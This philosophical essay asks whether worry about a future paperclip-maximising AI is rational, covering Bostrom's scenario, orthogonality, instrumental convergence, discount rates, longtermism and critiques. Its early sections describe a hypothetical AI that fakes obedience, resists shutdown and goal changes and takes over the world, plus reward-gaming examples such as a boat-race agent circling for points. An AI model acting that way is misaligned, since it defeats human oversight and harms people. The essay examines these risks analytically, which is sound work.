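# Is it rational to be concerned about a paperclip-maximising AI whose harms lie in the future?

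## The thought experiment, and what it takes for concern to be justified

The paperclip maximiser is an imagined artificial intelligence whose only final goal, the one thing it pursues for its own sake, is to make as many paperclips as possible. Philosophers and AI researchers use it as a thought experiment about superintelligence, a hypothetical intellect far more capable than the best human minds at nearly everything. In the story, the machine wipes out humanity without hostility, because people might interfere with paperclip production and their bodies contain usable material. It is the extreme case of a misaligned optimiser, an AI that is effective at pursuing a goal its makers would not endorse. Nobody has built one, so any harm it might do lies in the future. Whether it is rational to worry about it now depends partly on facts about AI and partly on how much a later harm should count.

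In the best-known version of the thought experiment, from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines an AI that manages production in a factory and has the final goal of maximising the manufacture of paperclips. The same goal would be harmless if given to a human manager. But the AI can make more paperclips if it plans better, so it works on its own intelligence, and each gain helps it make the next. Because people might switch it off, its best course while they still can is to behave well and raise no alarm. Once it is strong enough to withstand any human intervention, it no longer has a reason to cooperate. Bostrom calls this change the "treacherous turn". In the interview *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence* (2014), he says the AI would kill people both to prevent them from switching it off and to make paperclips from the atoms in their bodies.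 It would then convert the Earth, and after that a growing part of the universe, into paperclips.

Bostrom argues that a paperclip-maximising AI might well understand what the factory's owner meant, as John Danaher explains in a 2014 commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. But its final goal would still be paperclips, and the owner's intentions would matter to it only as useful information, for example in faking obedience. A fixed target of a million paperclips does not obviously help, because an AI that reasons in probabilities never becomes completely certain that it has reached the target. Making a few more, or recounting, therefore always has a slightly higher expected value than stopping. The designers could let it stop at 95% confidence, but Bostrom replies that nothing guarantees it would get to 95% in a way humans find sensible. Danaher admitted that he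 did not know what to make of these arguments, since it is hard to say which standards of plausibility apply to claims about what an advanced AI might do.

### Where the story comes from

The paperclip example is older than the version set in a factory. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) uses paperclips twice, once to show that a superintelligence could have a completely arbitrary goal and resist every attempt to alter it, and once to show how such a machine might come about if well-meaning programmers made a big mistake in designing its goals. In March 2003, a few months before Bostrom presented that essay at a conference, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, mentioned a machine intelligence making endless paperclips in a post to the Extropians mailing list. Bostrom probably wrote the paper well before the conference, so it is unclear who had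 the idea first. *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?* (Chen, 2014) reports that Bostrom wanted to correct the habit of picturing superintelligent machines as very clever maths nerds. Bostrom does not claim that this exact scenario will necessarily happen.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky draw different lessons from the thought experiment. In Bostrom's version, the designers specify the wrong goal. According to *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, an entry in the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, Yudkowsky has since said that the original point was a different failure, in which people give the AI some other goal and its internal processes settle on an aim that looks random to humans, such as making tiny molecular squiggles shaped like paperclips. Small examples of both failures already exist. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describe a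 system that was meant to win a boat race but was rewarded for points, so it steered in circles collecting them. Another system learned to gather shields in a game with monsters and kept gathering them in a game without monsters. If Yudkowsky's version is right, specifying the goal carefully would not be enough.

In *Paperclip maximizer*, Yudkowsky also defines the agent precisely. It always takes the action it expects to lead to the most paperclips, and it values an outcome in proportion to the number of paperclips multiplied by the seconds each one lasts, over the whole lifetime of the universe. Unlike most humans, the imagined AI is therefore perfectly patient, and values a paperclip-second a billion years from now as much as one today.

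### Two claims behind the story

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) presents the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, not wisdom or good values. To support the thesis, he borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his pains and pleasures in the normal way, except that he never cares about any that will fall on a future Tuesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but the man could still be a superb planner. Bostrom allows for some exceptions, since a very simple mind might have no room for complicated motives. The thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones people are likely to build.

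Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek similar means. Bostrom lists five: staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. An AI that places no value on its own survival still has a reason to survive if it can do more for its goal by continuing to exist. It also has a reason to refuse new goals, since a machine that no longer aims to make paperclips will make fewer of them. The same holds if the goal is to count grains of sand or calculate the digits of pi. Humans matter to such an agent as a possible threat and as a physical resource. Researchers disagree about how far the claim holds for real systems.

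### Three things called concern

People who say they are concerned about a paperclip-maximising AI may be reporting a belief that there is a real chance of one existing and doing harm. Only evidence and argument about AI can justify that belief, because the badness of an outcome doesn't make it more likely. Or they may be judging how bad the outcome would be, which is a moral question about who loses, how much, and whether the date of the loss matters. Someone can consistently think that human extinction is the worst thing that could happen and that a paperclip-maximising AI will not cause it. Bales and colleagues report a common position whose holders think catastrophe is unlikely, but so grave that they want to understand and reduce even small chances of it.

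Concern can also be a feeling, usually fear, together with a readiness to act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, theorists of emotion generally agree that emotions can be appropriate or inappropriate to their objects and that they typically come with changes in motivation. *A Paradox of Past-Directed Fear* (Blatter 2025) explains the usual ways of assessing emotions. Fear is fitting if the chance of harm to something valued is in fact above zero but short of certainty. On the standard definition, which Blatter goes on to revise, fear is warranted if the person has good reason to think it fitting. An emotion can be warranted without being fitting, like the joy of someone who reasonably but wrongly believes they have won the lottery. Similarly, fear of a misaligned AI could be reasonable on today's evidence even if the danger later turns out not to have been real. Whether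 fear is useful is a separate question. It can make people search for information, as when a nervous wedding guest stops to ask whether giving a toast is really dangerous, but it can also distort how they handle what they find.

On this account, the fear can be fitting even though the harm has not happened yet. Blatter observes that sadness is the fitting response once a harm has happened, and that dread or despair may be fitting when a harm is certain to come. Fear fits harms that may or may not happen. This test is easy to pass, though, because any chance above zero is enough. Some philosophers add that a fitting emotion must be in proportion to what is at stake, and most of the disagreement about AI is about proportion.

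### How much weight the concern deserves

A rough formula helps to keep the disagreements apart:

weight of concern = *p* × *L* × *D* × *a*

Here *p* is the probability of the catastrophe, *L* is the size of the loss, and *D* is the discount factor, the weight a harm still has after a given delay. The term *a* is how much action can change the outcome, which in the example below means the share of the risk that the action would remove. The formula measures how much reason there is to act or, without *a*, how bad the prospect is. These can differ, because someone can rationally find the prospect terrible while thinking that nothing they do would help.

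The discount factor depends on the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which the weight given to a future benefit or harm falls. At a yearly rate *r* and a delay of *t* years,

*D* = 1 / (1 + *r*)^*t*

At a discount rate of 3% a year, a harm ten years away keeps about 74% of its weight, and a harm a hundred years away keeps about 5%. At a rate of 0%, a harm keeps its full weight however far away it is.

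People usually give three reasons for a discount rate above zero. Later people will probably be richer, so gaining or losing a pound will matter less to them. Some other disaster may also prevent the future from arriving. And some people hold that what comes later counts for less simply because it is later, which economists and philosophers call pure time preference. If the estimate of *p* already allows for other disasters, allowing for them again in *D* would count them twice.

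Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 1% chance of a catastrophe that would kill 8 billion people ten years from now. Suppose also that the discount rate is 3% a year and that a safety programme would remove a tenth of the risk. One per cent of 8 billion is 80 million. Discounting reduces that to about 60 million, and a tenth of 60 million is 6 million. On these assumptions, the programme has the same weight as saving 6 million lives today for certain, and we would compare that figure with the programme's cost. The table changes one assumption at a time.

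| Assumption | *p* | *L* (people) | *D* | *a* | Weight (lives today) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1% | 8 billion | 0.74 | 10% | about 6 million |
| No discounting | 1% | 8 billion | 1 | 10% | 8 million |
| Harm in 100 years | 1% | 8 billion | 0.05 | 10% | about 400,000 |
| Chance of 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 8 billion | 0.74 | 10% | about 60,000 |
| A hundred times as many people count | 1% | 800 billion | 0.74 | 10% | about 600 million |
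| Nothing can be done | 1% | 8 billion | 0.74 | 0 | 0 |

Discounting at 3% a year removes about 95% of the weight given to harms a century away, but over ten years its effect is small compared with the uncertainty about the other terms. Multiplying the terms also assumes that a 1% chance of 8 billion deaths is exactly as bad as 80 million certain deaths, which not everyone accepts.

Discounting matters here because precautions use resources now and the harm comes later. If what we give up and what we gain come at about the same time, discounting shrinks both by about the same proportion, and the comparison between them stays the same. Bostrom makes this point about the AI itself in a footnote to the 2012 paper. He argues that an AI that discounted the future would still keep expanding into space, because the resources it will obtain in 100 million years are worth almost nothing to it today,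 but so are the resources it would use to send out a probe at that date.

Most objections to the concern are about one of the four terms. Doubts about instrumental convergence are about *p*. *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (AI Frontiers, 2025) also questions *p*, arguing that language models learn largely by imitating humans and do not appear to maximise anything. The psychologist Steven Pinker, quoted at length in the reading-group post *Superintelligence 12*, complains that stories of AI takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. His objection is also about *p*, as is the wider suspicion that the fear comes from human psychology and has little evidence behind it. If that suspicion is correct, extinction would be just as bad, but people would have less reason to expect it.

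Other critics dispute *L* rather than the probability. They may say that the concern is mere partiality towards the human species, or that AIs could be worthy successors to it. Some count only people who exist or will exist whatever happens, which excludes from the loss everyone the catastrophe would prevent from being born. The objection that the harm is too far off concerns *D*, and it is weaker the sooner the harm might come.

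That leaves *a*. In the 2014 interview, Bostrom called the question of whether to stop building AI somewhat idle, because there was no prospect of anyone doing so. An action may also increase the overall risk. In the 2003 essay, Bostrom argued that superintelligence, if feasible, will probably come sooner or later, and that until it does, humanity must face other dangers, such as weapons built with advanced nanotechnology, without its help. He concluded that the way to minimise the overall risk is to build superintelligence, with great care, as soon as possible. If he is right, a campaign for delay could have a negative *a*.

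## The view that a harm counts the same whenever it happens

Temporal neutrality is the view that the date of a harm does not in itself affect how much it matters. Someone who accepts it sets the rate of pure time preference at zero, so a death in a hundred years counts as much as a death tomorrow if the two are equally certain. They may still give less weight to a distant harm because it might never happen. If this view is right, it is a mistake to dismiss a paperclip maximiser merely because it does not exist yet.

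The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick gave an early and much-quoted statement of this view. He wrote that, from a universal point of view, the date at which someone lives "cannot affect the value of his happiness". *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, opens its discussion of utilitarianism with this passage. On this view, happiness matters because of what it is like for the person who has it, and the date makes no difference to that. Sidgwick allowed one exception, for uncertainty, because we know less about how our actions will affect later people and cannot be sure that there will be any.

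Early defenders of neutrality knew that people are impatient. Sidgwick, in *The Principles of Political Economy*, observed that a competitive market may not provide enough for benefits far in the future. Pigou (1920), in *The Economics of Welfare*, called people's discounting irrational and described government as the trustee of unborn generations. On this view, the interest rates people accept are evidence of how they behave, but little evidence of how bad a later death would be.

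The Cambridge mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey built the idea into economics. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), he asked how much of its income a nation should save, and assumed that it would not discount later enjoyments. He called such discounting "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination. In an earlier after-dinner talk, he had seemed more willing to discount. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023), the economist Ken-Ichi Akao explains the difference by saying that the talk expressed Ramsey's personal discount rate and the paper concerned society's. It seems sensible to read neutrality in general this way, as a claim about how bad outcomes are, which someone can accept while feeling little about the year 2300.

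### Distance in time and distance in space

The best-known argument for neutrality compares time with space. In *The Non-Identity Problem*, an extract from *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines shooting an arrow into a distant wood, where it wounds someone. If he should have known that somebody might be there, he is guilty of gross negligence, and neither the victim's distance nor his inability to say who it would be excuses him. He also imagines leaving broken glass in the undergrowth, where a child steps on it a hundred years later. He has harmed the child even though the child did not exist when he left the glass. An engineer whose AI system kills people decades after its release would be in much the same position.

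Distance in time tends to correlate with things that matter, such as how well we can predict an effect. Parfit argues that the correlation is too rough to support discounting by a fixed percentage per year. We can predict that nuclear waste will stay radioactive for thousands of years, but we may be unable to predict the result of next year's election. If uncertainty is the reason for caring less, we should estimate it and include it in *p* in the formula for the weight of a concern. Parfit made the case against discounting in connection with energy policy in *An Attack on the Social Discount Rate* (1981). In *Against the Social Discount Rate*, a 1992 essay with the economist Tyler Cowen, he gave an example from the later victim's perspective. You learn at twenty-one that you will soon die of cancer because Cleopatra once wanted an extra helping of dessert. It is hard to see how her living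 two thousand years earlier could justify that.

The comparison will not persuade everyone, because some people think that nearness matters. We usually accept that parents may favour their own children, so perhaps each generation may favour its contemporaries. Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, grants that moral philosophers broadly agree on a zero rate of pure time preference, but suspects that they have overlooked reasons of this kind. He also reports Parfit's reply that such reasons do not justify discounting grave harms. That reply seems strong where someone causes the harm, since a duty to help my neighbours first does not permit me to shoot arrows at strangers. It is weaker against a person who merely declines to pay for AI safety research, because that person is failing to help rather than causing harm.

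The glass example is also limited, because the child in it exists whether or not anyone drops the glass. Extinction would kill people and prevent later people from being born, and neutrality about dates does not settle whether preventing those births is a loss.

### How quickly compounding works

A discount rate looks small when we state it per year. The table gives the discount factor at three rates.

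| Delay | 1% a year | 3% a year | 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| 20 years | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| 100 years | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.008 |
| 500 years | 0.007 | 0.0000004 | 0.00000000003 |

Parfit points out that at an annual discount rate of 5%, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 500 years. It would take about 37 billion deaths in 500 years to count as much as one next year. At such a rate, catastrophes in the further future become morally trivial, and Parfit took this to suggest that the discount rate is indefensible.

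The discount rate matters very little for a harm that might come soon. Over five years, raising it from 1% to 5% reduces the harm's weight by about a fifth, whereas estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe commonly differ by a factor of ten or more. Discounting takes about 47 years to reduce a harm's weight tenfold at 5%, 78 years at 3% and 231 years at 1%. People who expect the danger within twenty years therefore have quite different reasons to care about this debate from people who expect it in two centuries. At 500 years, the choice between 1% and 5% changes the weight by a factor of more than 270 million, which is larger than any plausible disagreement about the other terms.

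Even if an AI catastrophe happened soon, much of the loss would lie further in the future. If humanity died out ten years from now, the deaths would occur that year, but the generations who would have followed would be missing for centuries. At a constant discount rate *r*, an endless series of equal yearly benefits is worth 1/*r* years of benefit today. Humanity's whole future, however long, is therefore worth at most about 33 years of the present at a 3% rate, and 20 years at 5%. So even for a nearby catastrophe, discounting can remove nearly all of the loss that consists of people who never live, while reducing the loss of people who die much less.

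### The Ramsey rule, and which parts of it apply to extinction

The discount rates that governments and economists use are mostly for money, and they mix several reasons together. The Ramsey rule separates them:

*ρ* = *δ* + *σ* × *g*

- *ρ* is the yearly rate at which society should discount an extra unit of consumption, meaning the goods and services people use.
- *δ* is the rate of pure time preference.
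- *g* is the yearly growth rate of consumption.
- *σ* is the elasticity of marginal utility, the percentage by which the value of an extra pound falls when the person receiving it becomes 1% richer.

The value today of an extra pound in year *t* is e^(−*δt*) × *U′*, where *U′* is the wellbeing that the pound brings to whoever gets it. The exponential factor shrinks at the rate *δ*. Consumption grows by *g* per cent a year, and each 1 per cent rise lowers *U′* by *σ* per cent, so *U′* shrinks at the rate *σ* × *g*. The product therefore shrinks at the sum of the two rates, *δ* + *σ* × *g*.

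Only *δ* discounts for time itself. The term *σ* × *g* is there because an extra pound benefits a rich person less than a poor one. That reason does not apply to deaths, since being killed is no smaller a loss for someone who consumes twice as much as we do. Ramsey made the same distinction in 1928. He argued that a person who can borrow and lend at an interest rate *r* must be equally pleased with £1 now and £(1 + *r*) next year, but may discount happiness itself at some other rate or not at all.

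Applying a discount rate for money to lives can cause a large error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calculates the best growth rate for a simple economy in which investment returns 5% a year, using the values of *δ* and *σ* from three economists' studies of climate change. The last column below, added here, shows the weight that each *δ* alone gives to a death a century away.

| Economist | *δ* | *σ* | *g* | *ρ* | Weight of a death in 100 years |
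|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cline (1992) | 0% | 1.5 | 3.3% | 5% | 1 |
| Nordhaus (1994) | 3% | 1 | 2.0% | 5% | 0.05 |
| Stern (2007) | 0.1% | 1 | 4.9% | 5% | 0.90 |

In this model all three discount money at the same rate, yet Cline gives the distant death twenty times the weight that Nordhaus does. Using a "5%" rate from a policy document to discount the harm of a future extinction would treat the whole 5% as pure time preference, which none of the three does.

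The growth term does affect the cost of precautions. If people will be much richer in 2050, paying for AI safety will hurt them less than it hurts us. That is a reason to wait, as long as the danger does not arrive first.

Sidgwick's exception for uncertainty also enters the rule, through the hazard rate, which is the chance per year, or per century, that humanity ceases to exist, given that it has survived until then. When we calculate expected wellbeing, the hazard rate works like *δ*, because wellbeing in the year 3000 counts only if somebody is alive to enjoy it. A neutral person can accept this without preferring the present. Without discounting, the value of an endless future can add up to infinity, which makes it hard to say that one endless future is better than another. Ramsey avoided this problem by adding up how far each year falls short of the best attainable level of enjoyment,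 which he called Bliss. A constant hazard rate also avoids it, by keeping the expected total finite, as long as the value of each year does not grow too fast.

Even a high risk of extinction gives a low discount rate by financial standards. A 20% chance of extinction per century is about 0.22% a year. Discounting at that rate reduces the weight of a harm ten years away by about 2% and a harm a century away by 20%, but it leaves almost no weight on a harm 5,000 years away.

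### From neutrality to longtermism

Neutrality becomes far more demanding when combined with an impersonal view, on which the loss of people who would otherwise have existed also counts. The loss from an existential catastrophe (human extinction, or the permanent loss of most of what humanity could have achieved) would then include every later life as well as the lives of the 8 billion people alive now. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue from premises like these that impact on the far future, roughly anything more than a century away, is the most important feature of our actions today.

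Much depends on how many later lives there would be. A typical mammal species lasts roughly a million years, and the Earth should stay habitable for humans for about a billion. Greaves and MacAskill set out several scenarios, four of which appear below. They count any descendants with comparable moral status as human, including digital ones.

| Scenario | Length (centuries) | Lives per century | Future lives |
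|---|---|---|---|
| Earth only, for as long as a typical mammal species | 10^4 | 10^10 | 10^14 |
| Earth only, with digital minds | 10^4 | 10^14 | 10^18 |
| Solar System | 10^8 | 10^19 | 10^27 |
| Milky Way | 10^11 | 10^25 | 10^36 |

Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate is an expected 10^24 future lives. This kind of average depends almost entirely on the largest scenario one does not rule out, and even a 0.01% chance of filling the Milky Way adds 10^32 expected lives. Greaves and MacAskill recognise the problem with resting a case on tiny chances of enormous populations, so they also run the argument with a low estimate of 10^18 and a restricted estimate of 10^14, which assumes that nobody ever leaves the Earth and that digital minds never exist.

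"The Case for Strong Longtermism" assumes at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction this century, and its guess is that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. That spending would reduce the probability of catastrophe by one in 100,000, so each $100 would reduce it by one in a trillion. This is worth 100 lives on the paper's restricted estimate of the number of future lives, and a trillion on its main estimate. Mosquito nets save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100, so AI safety spending does 4,000 times as much good even on the restricted estimate. The paper's figures for pandemic prevention and asteroid detection do not beat mosquito nets on that estimate.

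These numbers are uncertain, and Greaves and MacAskill admit that no hard evidence supports their estimate for AI safety. They also say it is crucial to their argument that the subject is neglected, so the return should fall as spending rises. To get a result in which AI safety saves fewer lives per dollar than mosquito nets, they set the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.001% and the share of that risk that $1 billion would prevent at 0.001%, which gives 0.001 lives per $100. They consider that combination unreasonable. The estimate of what money can achieve seems to me the weakest part of the argument, since someone could think a catastrophe quite likely and still doubt that anyone knows how to spend money to prevent it.

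The argument also depends on neutrality about when harms happen. Greaves and MacAskill say that even a modest rate of pure time preference would defeat it. The restricted estimate assumes 100 million new lives a year for a million years. At a rate of 1% a year, all those lives are worth at most 10 billion lives today, so $100 of AI safety spending saves the equivalent of at most 0.01 lives today, which is less than the same amount spent on the nets. A zero rate has wide support among philosophers, but only 38% of economists in a survey of those who work on discounting endorsed it. Many of the arguments against a zero rate concern how much it would require people to sacrifice now.

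### If the danger never passes

The philosopher David Thorstad objects to the longtermist conclusion without disputing neutrality, expected value or the impersonal view. His paper *High risk, low reward* argues against the idea that reducing existential risk has astronomical value and claims, surprisingly, that believing the risk is high makes this idea harder to defend.

The argument starts from a simple model that Toby Ord, another philosopher, devised. Every century of human existence has the same value *v*. Every century carries the same risk *r* of extinction, and nothing of value follows extinction. If humanity gets through the present century, the expected value of that century and all later ones is

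*v* + (1 − *r*)*v* + (1 − *r*)²*v* + … = *v*/*r*

The chance of getting through this century is 1 − *r*, so the future is worth (1 − *r*) × *v*/*r* today, where *v* is the value of one century. At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries, and at 0.1% it is worth nearly a thousand.

Now suppose that we cut this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leave later centuries as they were. The chance of survival rises by *f* × *r*. Survival is worth *v*/*r*, so the gain is

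*f* × *r* × *v*/*r* = *f* × *v*

Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human existence, whether that risk is 20% or 2%. A higher risk gives us more danger to remove, but it also means that the people we save will probably not have long before something else kills them. Even eliminating this century's risk is worth no more than one century. If we compare equal percentage points instead of equal fractions, the reduction is worth less when the risk is higher. Removing one point is worth 5% of a century when the risk is 20%, and half a century when it is 2%.

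If each century contains 10 billion lives and the total risk of extinction is 20% per century, humanity can expect to survive for five more centuries, or 50 billion lives. Greaves and MacAskill think $100 can reduce the risk by one in a trillion, which would then save 0.05 lives. That is twice as many as the same money would save if spent on mosquito nets, but a two-thousandth of the restricted longtermist estimate.

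The probability of an AI catastrophe still matters, because *f* is a fraction of the total existential risk. If a safety programme removes a tenth of the danger from AI, and AI accounts for a twentieth of all existential risk, then *f* is 0.5%. If AI accounts for nearly all of it, *f* is close to 10%. Evidence that AI is a larger part of the problem therefore raises the value of working on it, up to the ceiling that the model sets. That ceiling is not low, since a tenth of a century of human existence is equivalent to a billion lives, which would justify a good deal of concern by any ordinary standard. Thorstad accepts that some ways of reducing existential risk may be worth paying for solely for their benefits to people alive today.

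Several changes to the model raise the value of reducing risk by less than one might expect. If each century is better than the last, so that the tenth is worth ten times the first, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 50 centuries when the risk is 0.2% per century, but only half a century when it is 20%. If humanity spreads through space in every direction and value grows with the cube of time, the same cut is worth about 60 centuries at 20% risk. Cutting the risk by 10% in every future century gains five-ninths of a century at 20% risk. In each version, assuming a high risk lowers the expected value of later centuries, much as pure time preference would lower their weight.

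### Whether the danger might pass

The best reply is that risk will not stay constant. On what Thorstad, following the astronomer Carl Sagan, calls the time of perils hypothesis, humanity has acquired the power to destroy itself before learning to control that power. If it survives the next few centuries, the risk will drop to a much lower level and stay there. Let the dangerous period last *N* centuries, counting this one, and let *S* be the value of a future that begins once it is over. Cutting this century's risk by *f* then gains

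*f* × *v* × [1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*] + *f* × *r* × (1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1) × *S*

The term before the plus sign cannot exceed one century's value, so any large gain comes from the term with *S*, which is the extra chance of reaching safety multiplied by the value of safety. The table shows the gain from a 10% cut in risk when the risk during the dangerous period is 20% per century. Gains are measured in centuries of human existence.

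| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

So the reply can work, but only if the period of danger is short and the world is very safe afterwards. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day. One faces it for a weekend and has a long, happy life ahead if they survive, so they should try very hard to stay alive. The other faces it for a year and is almost certain to die whatever they do, so they would do better to enjoy the time they have.

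Thorstad doubts that there are good grounds for expecting risk to fall so sharply. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but neither explains in much detail how wisdom would reduce the risk that much. Political unity might be part of it, because a single country has too little reason to pay for everyone's safety. But a country with 5% of the world's population already has 5% of the total stake in survival, so Thorstad reckons that uniting the world would multiply that stake by twenty at most, which would help but is much less than the change the pessimist needs.

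Leopold Aschenbrenner makes a more exact argument with an economic model. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so a society that allocates its resources well shifts more of them to safety until the risk approaches zero. Thorstad thinks this is among the best arguments available. He mainly objects that consumption drives the risk in the model, whereas the people most worried about extinction blame new technology, particularly misaligned AI. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a device for steering asteroids away from the Earth could steer them towards it. And real governments may not allocate resources well, because each would prefer the others to pay.

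Settling other planets would protect against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord estimates the existential risk from all natural causes over the next century at one in ten thousand, compared with one in six for existential risk overall. Thorstad finds it hard to imagine a superintelligence that takes over the whole Earth and is then defeated by a few colonists on Mars.

He leaves aside the argument that AI itself might end the dangerous period, perhaps by giving a single authority the power to manage every other risk. In the case of the paperclip maximiser, this is surely the most important argument. Anyone who believes that a superintelligence with a bad goal could take permanent control of the world has some reason to believe that one with a good goal could prevent later catastrophes. Greaves and MacAskill make the related argument that rule by a superintelligence could last as long as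 civilisation does, because software can copy itself and does not age. If the danger ended with this century and the later risk were 0.1% per century, cutting a 20% risk this century by a tenth would add about 20 centuries to humanity's expected future. That figure depends on a prediction about what a successful superintelligence would do, and people who doubt that an AI could take over will probably also doubt that one could prevent later catastrophes.

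## The view that later harms may count for less

People who defend pure time preference usually claim that people living now have reasons to care less about a death in 2126 than about a death today. They seldom think that the later death is a smaller loss to the person who dies. Mogensen compares this to his own marriage. He cares more about his wife than about anyone else, but he doesn't think that other people have a lower moral status than she does. If the comparison is fair, someone could accept that a death is equally bad whenever it happens and still worry less about a paperclip maximiser whose victims will live long after us.

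### How much the present would have to give up

The American economist Kenneth Arrow objected to a zero rate because it might oblige people to save too much. Suppose that only the present generation can make a certain investment, and that each pound invested slightly reduces its wellbeing but brings a small benefit to every one of infinitely many later generations. If all generations count equally, people ought to invest more, however much they have already invested. Arrow called this "an incredible and unacceptable strain on the present generation". Greaves reports in *Discounting for climate change* that, on assumptions that look plausible, he calculated that counting all generations equally would require people to save more than two thirds of their income.

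A simple economy shows where a figure like this comes from. Suppose that investment returns *R* a year and that people save a share *s* of their income, so that income grows at *s* × *R*. By the Ramsey rule, they are saving the right amount when *R* equals *δ* + *σ* × *g*, the sum of pure time preference and the allowance for growing wealth. Putting *s* × *R* in place of the growth rate *g* gives

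*s* = (1 − *δ*/*R*) / *σ*

The table shows the share of income that people should save if investment returns 5% a year.

| *σ* | *δ* = 0% | *δ* = 1% | *δ* = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 67% | 53% | 27% |
| 2 | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| 3 | 33% | 27% | 13% |

Pure time preference reduces the burden, but so does a higher *σ*, which has nothing to do with dates. One study that Greaves cites estimates *σ* at between 2 and 4, based on the insurance people buy. Some economists therefore answer Arrow by choosing a higher *σ*. Others assume more technical progress, which makes later people richer without any saving on our part.

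Someone can also think that later wellbeing matters equally but deny that people must always do whatever leads to the best outcome. Many of us already think this about global poverty. Greaves finds the sacrifice objection more compelling for future generations than for global poverty, because the people we would be making ourselves poor for will probably be richer than we are. But it is still an objection to a duty, and it doesn't settle how bad the later harm would be. Arrow's position seems similar. In a lecture, he assumed that each generation knows it ought to treat all generations equally, but does not feel compelled to sacrifice itself completely to that obligation.

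In Arrow's example, people today make large sacrifices so that people who will exist in any case can be a little better off. Preventing extinction is a poor example of what worried him. The $1 billion safety programme that Greaves and MacAskill imagine would cost about 12 cents for each person alive, and its purpose is to make sure there are later people at all. Arrow's objection applies much better to a longtermist who would keep asking for money as long as each extra dollar reduced the risk at all.

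The economist Tjalling Koopmans, in 1960, and later writers proved that treating all dates alike, without discounting, conflicts with other conditions that a ranking of endless futures seems to need. Some economists reject one of those conditions, and others reply that humanity will not last for ever. For practical purposes, the best answer is Partha Dasgupta's, that any positive discount rate, however small, avoids the conflict. Greaves gives the example of 10^−100 per cent a year. At that rate a harm a million years away keeps practically all its weight, so Koopmans's result does not weaken concern about AI.

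### Family ties between generations

Mogensen defends what he calls discounting for kinship. The next generation are our children and the one after that our grandchildren, and the special concern we may have for relatives weakens as the relationship becomes more distant. He rejects Parfit's claim that such ties cannot justify discounting grave harms, with a persuasive counterexample. Many people think it permissible to divert a runaway trolley from five strangers towards one, but they would have much stronger reasons against doing so if the one were their own child.

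Most future people will not be my descendants, though, so family ties seem to give me no reason to prefer the strangers of 2050 to the strangers of 2250. Mogensen answers by considering humanity as a whole. Suppose two women can save only two of three drowning people, and only if they work together. The three are one woman's son, the other's daughter, and a stranger to them both. Neither woman has any special reason to prefer the other's child to the stranger, but together they have most reason to save their two children. Similarly, the present generation as a group might have reason to favour the next generation as a group.

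Kinship justifies less discounting than many economists want. It adds to the concern we owe everybody, so even a remote descendant should not count for less than a stranger alive today. A constant rate of 1.5% a year would make one person now count for as much as about 1,710 people in 500 years. Mogensen considers that excessive clan loyalty and suggests that the weight of a future life should never fall below 1/500. Very large future populations could then still dominate our decisions. On Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate, spending on AI safety would still do eight times as much good as spending on mosquito nets, even if each future life counted for only 1/500.

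If the catastrophe came within a few decades, its victims would be people alive today and their children, so family ties would be a reason for more concern.

### Nearness in time and the direction of causes

A bolder position is that nearness in time always strengthens some of our duties, including the duty to save lives. Lloyd (2021) defends it in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations* with the example of a woman who will spend the rest of her life in a military bunker. One missile will destroy a town of 5,000 people in five days, and another will destroy a different town in seventy years, when 6,000 people will live there. She can stop only one. Many of the people Lloyd asked thought she should save the 5,000.

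Surveys give this intuition some support. In a 2003 study by Shane Frederick, 64% of people said that a death from pollution a hundred years from now was as bad as one next year. But Frederick also asked how many lives a programme would have to save a hundred years from now to be as good as one that saved 100 lives this year. The median answer was 324, which corresponds to a discount rate of about 1.2% a year. Frederick worried that merely asking people to make such a choice suggests to them that they ought to discount.

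Lloyd uses physics to explain the duty. At any moment, a person can influence only the later events that a signal travelling no faster than light could reach. Lloyd calls these events the person's region of moral concern. The woman in the bunker and the people threatened in five days have nearly the same region, but people living seventy years from now will be unable to affect the decades in between. Lloyd thinks that sharing a field of responsibility creates a special tie, much as friendship or nationality does.

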